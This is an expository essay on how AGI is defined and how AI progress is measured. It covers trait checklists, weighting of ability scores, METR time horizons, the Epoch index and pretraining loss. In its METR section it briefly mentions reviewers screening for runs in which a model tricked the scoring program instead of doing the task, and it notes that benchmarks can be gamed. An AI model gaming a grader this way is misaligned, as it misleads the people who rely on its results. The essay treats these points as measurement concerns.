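In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). They looked for traits listed in a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, including reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They wrote their own tasks in mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields, partly because GPT-4 might already have seen the answers to published tests. In one task, for example, GPT-4 wrote code that drew a unicorn. The researchers judged the results themselves.

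Many critics accused Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, of hyping the model for commercial reasons. Sam Altman also distanced himself, calling GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited". The researchers themselves reported that GPT-4 planned badly and did not learn from experience, so it lacked two of the traits they had started with. They could call it an "early" version only by assuming that later models would fill these gaps. That assumption has turned out to be partly right, since later models plan far better, but learning from experience has proved much harder.

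### Levels of AGI

Later in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which replaced the yes-or-no question with two scales. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, one scale is how many tasks a system can do and the other is how well it does them. On these scales, Deep Blue was strong but narrow, and an early language model such as GPT-2 was perhaps general but weak.

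DeepMind measured performance against people skilled at the task. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled person across a wide range of tasks, an "expert" AGI does as well as the top 10%, and the highest level requires beating everyone. The lowest level, "emerging", roughly matches an unskilled person. DeepMind put the chatbots of 2023 there, and a 2025 update of the paper left AI at the same level.

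Comparing AI with skilled people is sensible, because employers don't hire people at random. The other scale, which measures the range of tasks AI can do, is weaker. DeepMind asked for "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. But nobody can count tasks without first deciding where one ends and the next begins. Testers will find that AI can do most things if they divide mathematics into twenty subjects and treat "organise the repair of a house" as one task, but not if they divide up the house repair instead.

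Earlier in 2026, Todd thought AI was clearly short of the competent level. He wrote that models couldn't beat children at Pokémon and were worse than almost everyone at managing tasks longer than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from experience for longer than about a week. Lists of failures go out of date fast, and GPT-6 Astra's results on computer use now make his point about websites much weaker.

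DeepMind tried again in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. According to Kahn, it lists ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. An AGI would have to match the median adult on all ten. This standard is easier than the 2023 one in each area, since most adults are not skilled at most things, but harder overall because a system can't skip any area. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where existing tests were weakest, so any scores for those five at the time would have been guesses.

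### A definition with a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts a number on how far today's AI is from AGI, which it defines as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult. The paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide what that involves. The theory draws on about a century of research into which mental test scores rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at one memory test tend to be good at others, so the theory groups those tests under a broad ability.

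Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10 points.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar kinds of problem | 0 | 7 |
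| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
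| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition describes a set of tasks rather than a fixed exam, so anyone can use the best tests available to judge whether a model can do them. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers, but it also means two honest graders can reach different totals.

The list comes from psychologists, who did not design it for AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the list with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop long-term memory after seeing that models lack it. The same paper points out that the psychologists did not choose how to adapt the tests to machines or how much each ability should count. Hendrycks and colleagues made those choices later.

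The psychological theory includes sensory and physical abilities such as smell, touch and movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), but Hendrycks and colleagues left these out of their ten abilities. The omission is reasonable for a definition about the mind, but an AI without these abilities might be unable to run a laboratory, which could matter for TAI. They acknowledge that their score does not directly predict automation, and they separately define an AI that could do all AI research by itself. Such an AI might arrive before or after AGI.

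### What the total depends on

The total is a weighted average, the sum of each ability's score multiplied by its weight. Equal weights are a choice like any other, even though they look neutral. Suppose someone thinks academic ability matters most and gives 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, leaving the other seven abilities to share the remaining 40%. Someone else thinks memory matters most and gives 20% to each of the three memory abilities instead. With the published scores, the totals are as follows.

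| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 41% | 74% |
| 20% each for working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval | 24% | 44% |

So on the same test results, GPT-5 was either three-quarters of the way to AGI or less than half of the way, depending on how the abilities were weighted. The gap widens if the weights can vary more, and GPT-5's total can be anywhere from 28.5% to 78.5% if the only limit is that every ability counts for at least 5%.

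Dividing the list differently has a similar effect. The version of the theory described in *A minimal dynamical model* treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. For example, a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, but news reports have mostly quoted the total.

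In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to averaging itself, because an average lets excellent mathematics cancel out a missing memory. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable number p:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. On an earlier set of scores that had put GPT-5 at 58% and GPT-4 at 27%, the new measure gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

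The complaint about averages is a good one, but the new figures depend on another arbitrary choice. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one hundredth would give about 39%, and nobody can measure a model's memory finely enough to say which is right. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small improvements. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

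Fourati defends the stricter measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which versions of the model scored between about 10% and 18%. Percentages from different scales can easily be close by chance, so the match would need to hold for many models to be strong evidence for the measure.

### Gaps that did not close

The published scores are also evidence about whether more progress of the same kind will fill the gaps. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points were for sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could not handle images or sound. Most of the rest were for reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve in the two and a half years between the models.

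If those three abilities had stayed where they were while the other seven became perfect, the total would have stopped at 77%, even though extending its trend would have put it at 100% around early 2029. You therefore can't tell from a rising total whether progress is on course to finish the whole list or only the easy parts.

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models would surely do better on reasoning. An updated score for memory storage would be the most useful, because that score did not change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

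### Claims that AGI is already here

Some people think today's AI already has enough of the traits on the list. In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. Their evidence, excerpted by the news site Briefly, includes a Turing test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The comment also cites language models that won gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. Chen and colleagues add that no human is good at everything either, so gaps in a machine's abilities don't by themselves rule out human-level intelligence.

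That last point is right, so one silly mistake is not decisive. The positive evidence is less secure. Kahn notes that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 despite having hardly any other human abilities. An Olympiad medal is good evidence that a teenager could learn to do many other things, because these abilities tend to go together in people. Whether they also go together in language models is the question in dispute.

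Jensen Huang has said twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, though he added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Kahn reports that later in the conversation Huang said there was zero chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia.

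On 6 September, Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2026). Shortly before, he had called the term AGI effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, a fair question since Huang's post called for 400,000 Nvidia chips to come online. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus argued on his blog that Astra still fell short of the usual definitions and that good results on particular benchmarks don't show general ability.

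Three days earlier, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) had called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, and had welcomed signs that it builds explicit models of unfamiliar environments. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. METR later found something close to this.

### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. Chen and colleagues consider a hypothesis dogma if it always predicts that AI will fail just beyond its latest success. The consultancy Forrester makes the charge against Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester says that in the argument with Huang he turned to ten harder tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

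The dates count against this charge. Marcus made the bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, almost a year before *A Definition of AGI* came out and well before Astra. In September he knew of no AI that had managed any of the ten tasks. He does have two standards and can always cite the harder one, but he didn't invent it in response to Astra's success.

Forrester had also written its own list in advance, in August 2025. To pass, software must be able to teach itself new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. Forrester judged that Astra clearly passes on tools, because it wrote new programs while playing unfamiliar games, and just about passes on learning, although it loses what it learned when the session ends. Forrester called collaboration the "thin leg" and concluded that AGI is here but "just barely competent".

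Publishing the criteria first was good practice. But Forrester's first stage of AGI requires only a system that works well in one domain under close supervision, and earlier writers used the word "general" to exclude systems that work in one domain. So people can also loosen the criteria for AGI, making it easier for today's systems to qualify. Businesses sometimes use a different kind of criterion altogether. A 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate $100 billion in profits, a definition that products without general intelligence, such as a successful phone, could also meet.

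Critics are sometimes right to change their minds about a test. The chatbot Eliza, built in the 1960s, convinced some users that it understood them by asking questions such as "Why do you think that is?" People learned from this that a conversation can be a weaker test than it looks, and they learned the same about chess after Deep Blue. Critics have learned something from a result if they say what the test failed to measure and what would measure it better, rather than only saying that the result doesn't count.

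Whether to call a system AGI matters less for TAI. If Astra is AGI in Forrester's sense, then AGI of that kind can exist alongside 4.0% unemployment and an economy that looks much as it did before. The useful question is which abilities would produce a transformation.

### Lists built on dependence

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed one way of choosing such abilities in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. A canary in AI is an advance that gives early warning of larger ones. Their method has four steps:

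1. Choose the event that you want warning of, such as AI that can do most human work.
2. Ask experts which abilities AI would need for this and does not yet have.
3. Have the experts draw a map of these abilities together, with an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would help to bring about the second.
4. Look for the abilities with the most arrows leading out of them. These are the canaries, and researchers should watch them closely.

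Suppose the experts' map has arrows from "learning from experience" to running long projects, adapting to a new job and working in a team, but none from "composing a symphony". An ordinary trait list might give both the same weight. On the map, only learning from experience is a canary, even if composing a symphony would get far more press coverage.

Unlike trait lists, Cremer and Whittlestone's mapping method tries to show how one ability leads to the next. Its weakness is that the arrows between abilities are opinions. Before Deep Blue, many experts would have drawn an arrow from general reasoning to world-class chess, but Deep Blue reached that level without general reasoning, by searching through positions very fast. Cremer and Whittlestone offered their maps as illustrations of the method, and such a map would need regular correction as surprises came in.

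In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024), who work at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, work backward from a dangerous capability that would cross a "red line", meaning that the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They break this final capability down into precursory capabilities, without which it would be impossible, and place each in a zone according to how close it is to the red line. They want developers to test their models for the precursors during development and report what they find to a government AI safety institute before release. The closer the zone is to the red line, the more tightly the institute would guard the information.

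The same breakdown works for harmless abilities. To keep a company's accounts for a year without help, a system must be able to read invoices, add correctly, notice its own mistakes and remember decisions from months earlier. A system that lacks that memory can't do the job, however well it adds.

Necessary abilities of this kind support conclusions in one direction much better than in the other. Write C for the final capability and N for an ability that C requires. If a model lacks N, the probability that it has C is zero. If the model has N, Bayes' rule gives:

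P(C given N) = P(C) / P(N)

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new model has C. If half of such models have N, then finding N raises the chance to 20%. If 90% of them have it, finding N raises the chance only to 11%. A long list of precursors that nearly every model has already met may therefore look alarming or exciting but be weak evidence of C. It is more useful to test for the rarest precursors.

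Pistillo and Stix's zones share a problem with ordinary lists. A model could have nine of ten precursors and still be far from the final capability if the tenth is much harder than the others, so somebody has to judge how difficult the remaining steps are.

Todd also wants to replace the argument about AGI with a short list of abilities, each chosen for the effects it would have. AI that automates AI research could speed up AI progress, and might exist before AI that can do most other jobs. AI that can do most remote work would earn money to pay for further research. AI that can make its own chips, solar panels and software could start a feedback loop in industry. This list is much more closely tied to TAI than psychological tests are, because each item comes with a reason to expect large effects. These reasons can be wrong, but people can debate each one separately.

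### Strange intelligence

Scores and levels both place intelligence on a line, with narrow AI at the bottom, people somewhere in the middle and superintelligence at the top. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and there are a great many goals and environments, with no correct way of sorting and weighing them. One formula can give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives a very different answer.

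A single scale works well enough for rating people because human abilities come in familiar combinations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things, worse than a child at others, and prone to mistakes in its best subjects that no expert would make. They point out that humans also look strange from other points of view, since we can't sense electric fields in water and we fall for optical illusions.

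They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extraordinary skills with serious deficits. Schneider warns against expecting AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent. On her view, a chatbot that at least matched us at everything would be far ahead of us at some things, so AI may never go through an ordinary human-level stage. Someone waiting for that stage as a sign could miss the approach of more powerful AI.

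The objection is strongest against *Sparks of AGI*, because a system can be an "early version" of AGI only if there is a known route from one to the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests. Language models now score higher on them than the average person, but nobody concludes from this that they can do everything the average person can.

Arbitrary weights also seriously undermine the total in *A Definition of AGI*, as the different weightings of GPT-5's scores show. But GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks equal or higher under any weighting. A model with full marks on all ten would likewise score 100% under any weighting. Arbitrary weights make it impossible to say how far along a model is, but we can still say that it has improved or finished the list. DeepMind's 2026 standard avoids the problem of weights because it requires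 an AI to match the median adult on all ten faculties. So does Greg Brockman's description, reported by R&D World, of an AGI that is "still going to be jagged" but has a high floor on almost any intellectual task.

The 2023 *Levels of AGI* falls in between. Its percentiles make good sense for a single task, but it is hard to decide what counts as a wide range of tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel show that no weighting is correct for intelligence in general, but some weightings can be much better than others for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to know whether AI could run a research programme has good reason to give more weight to planning than to musical judgement. Some traits likewise matter more for TAI, which is one reason to prefer lists like Todd's.

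Canaries and precursory capabilities need no overall scale, but the objection still applies to them for a different reason. When experts say that one ability requires another, they are probably thinking of how people do it. A strange intelligence may acquire the ability in another way, so it could appear before its supposed precursor, and the list would give no warning.

Long-term memory is the best current test of this. Models lack it, so developers give them very long inputs, which can hold a whole code base, and let them search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive and won't be enough for work that builds up over days or weeks, so the workarounds create an illusion of generality. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, a contortion may simply be how a strange intelligence remembers. Astra's results on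 ARC-AGI-3 support that view over short periods, because its score rose sharply when OpenAI changed how the system preserved its reasoning between steps, without changing the model. But a game lasts for one session, and the disputed cases are jobs that last for months.

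## Trend lines: how fast measured capabilities are growing

A checklist describes AI at one moment, so someone who claims that AI is partway to becoming transformative also has to show that its capabilities are growing, and ideally how fast. The best-known trend line in AI plots the length of the tasks that leading models can complete against the models' release dates. Length is one of the differences between a job that lasts for months and a game that lasts one session.

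### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure comes from METR, where Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
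2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
3. The model gets software tools and attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.
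4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line.

The curve is a logistic function. Write t for the length of a task, h for the time horizon and b for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

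P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, this gives 50%. For a model with a two-hour horizon and b = 1, it gives 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR uses "long task" to mean work like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

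The human hours are how long a task would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer on their first day. Someone who already knew the project would need less time, perhaps only a tenth as much by one estimate Naam mentions.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model in METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of many models with a larger set of tasks. The table combines some of those figures with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

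| Model | Released | Time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The ranges get very wide at the bottom of the table because METR had few long tasks. Its January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Changing the tasks also changed the trend, although no model had improved. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (range 107 to 161). METR thinks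 the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Analysis choices also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), subtitled *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

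METR kept its time-horizon chart but replaced the tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time reported in March 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the leading horizon would have been about seven hours by November.

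People who follow this closely have also struggled to predict how fast horizons will grow. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a leading horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she considered this much too low, because Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than double its horizon. November's 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

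Other measurements agree more on how fast time horizons are growing than on how long they are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds similar exponential trends in several other fields, including self-driving, but the horizons themselves vary a great deal. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. It estimates a horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, about seven times METR's.

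### Extending the line

Forecasters rely on this trend heavily. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The extrapolation itself is easy. If D is the doubling time, then:

months needed = D × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167/27) = 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. If each takes seven months, it would get there in about 18 months, in spring 2028. The same calculation in March 2025, starting from one hour and using seven months, gave a date of mid-2029. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or between about two and three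 and a half years at these rates.

METR's estimate of the present horizon may be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which changes the date for month-long tasks by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the growth rate. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, for example, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger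 people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

The ability to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability is also much more useful in some jobs than in others. A tool that fails half the time is still very useful if a manager can check a month's work in an afternoon, but close to useless if checking takes three weeks.

The calculation also assumes that METR can find month-long tasks that a program can score, and can afford to time people on them. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. The trend could therefore continue for some time after people can no longer measure it well.

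### Clean tasks and real work

As METR stresses, its tasks are much tidier than most jobs. The agents it tested did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. The tasks also resemble what AI companies train their models to do. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. One or two more successes there would raise a model's time horizon significantly, and a company could buy training data for such tasks. Companies probably have other reasons to train on them, but the horizon would rise either way.

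OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we take three and six hours as typical lengths and fit METR's formula to each month's two rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 55 minutes to about 2 hours 20 minutes. This rough calculation implies a doubling every five months, close to METR's rate, but the October horizon is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

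By the same calculation, the horizon at 80% success hardly moves, from about 13 minutes to 17, because agents improved most on the long tasks and the curve became flatter (b falls from 1 to 0.66). The curve is drawn through only two points, and 17 minutes is far outside their range. But Naam, who had more detailed data and adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, gets 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Progress has therefore been slow at 80% reliability, though it looks quite fast at 50%. OpenAI warns, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that staff may have started giving the agents different work as the models improved.

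METR's own 80% figures deserve similar caution. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't treat easy and hard tasks separately, and METR (2026) acknowledges that a model can end up with a lower 80% horizon by getting better at very hard tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the true horizon more than the easy ones raise it. This affects all models alike, so by the post's estimate it would push forecast dates back by at most about a year.

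### A combined index and the question of acceleration

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability θ, each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a steepness k, and a computer looks for the values that best reproduce the actual results using:

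expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

The index can score a model that hasn't taken every test, and it can keep rising after models have mostly solved the easier benchmarks. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The Russian report gives Epoch's estimate of progress as 14 points a year since the end of 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. By Naam's rule, these rates imply doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months, which fits METR's recent estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmarks and METR's tasks both lean toward problems with checkable answers.

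Epoch AI also tested whether progress has sped up by looking for a break in the trend on four measures. It found acceleration on three but not on WeirdML, where models work without outside tools, a kind of work companies have not focused on in recent training. The test might also have missed a break in WeirdML, because only about a year of its results predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch warns that fields without automatic checks may not have sped up as much.

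Whether progress appears to be speeding up also depends on which models people count. thezvi notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including the company's unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Outsiders normally see only the public models, so they will tend to notice a change in pace late.

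### Pretraining loss

Time horizons and benchmark indexes measure finished products. Pretraining loss measures an earlier stage, when a model has learned only to predict text. The model reads text that it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

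L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

The smooth fall in loss with more compute that OpenAI researchers, including Jared Kaplan, found in 2020 is called a scaling law. A common form is:

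L(C) = L_min + A × C^(−a)

In the formula L = L_min + A·C^(−a), L is the model's loss, C is the compute, A and a are constants that researchers fit to the data, and L_min is the loss that remains however large the model gets, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Early estimates of a for language models were around 0.05. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above the minimum, and halving that part of the loss takes about a million times as much compute. So even if compute keeps growing by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year.

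*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports loss values for the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The table lists those values beside the abilities OpenAI associates with them, as Free Press Journal (*OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*) and Hindustan Times (*OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*) report them.

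| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | below 2.2 | big advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | further new abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

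METR calculated from these data that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Given the scaling law, more compute alone is unlikely to explain the speedup. OpenAI attributes it mainly to its long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could set off many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as happened in mathematics. He therefore wants AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

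Several objections concern the measurement. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so longer tokens, which are harder to guess, can raise it even if the model is no worse. Comparing companies is harder still, because they use different tokenizers and training data.

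Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, for instance by training on more text that resembles the test text. He also thinks a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable without lowering their pretraining loss.

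Loss alone can miss large gains in capability. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Over the same period, the WeirdML time horizon rose from 24 minutes to more than 30 hours. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning, so someone who tracked only loss would have concluded that AI had stalled. The 2026 figures still matter because they suggest that pretraining, which had contributed little for some time, is now improving quickly as well.

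### Scales without equal steps

Gregory Lewis objects that benchmarks can rank models without showing how far apart they are. His objection applies to all these graphs, because whether progress is fast, or speeding up, depends on those distances. For example, on a benchmark of making scientific breakthroughs, going from 0% to 1% would change the world, and later gains would matter less.

Suppose three models, released six months apart, have horizons of one, four and sixteen hours. In hours, the second gain (12) is four times the first (3), so progress is accelerating. In doublings, both gains are two, so progress is steady. If we score each model by the square root of its number of doublings, the scores are 0, 1.4 and 2, so progress is slowing down. All three scales put the models in the same order, and we can't determine from the test results which one measures ability.

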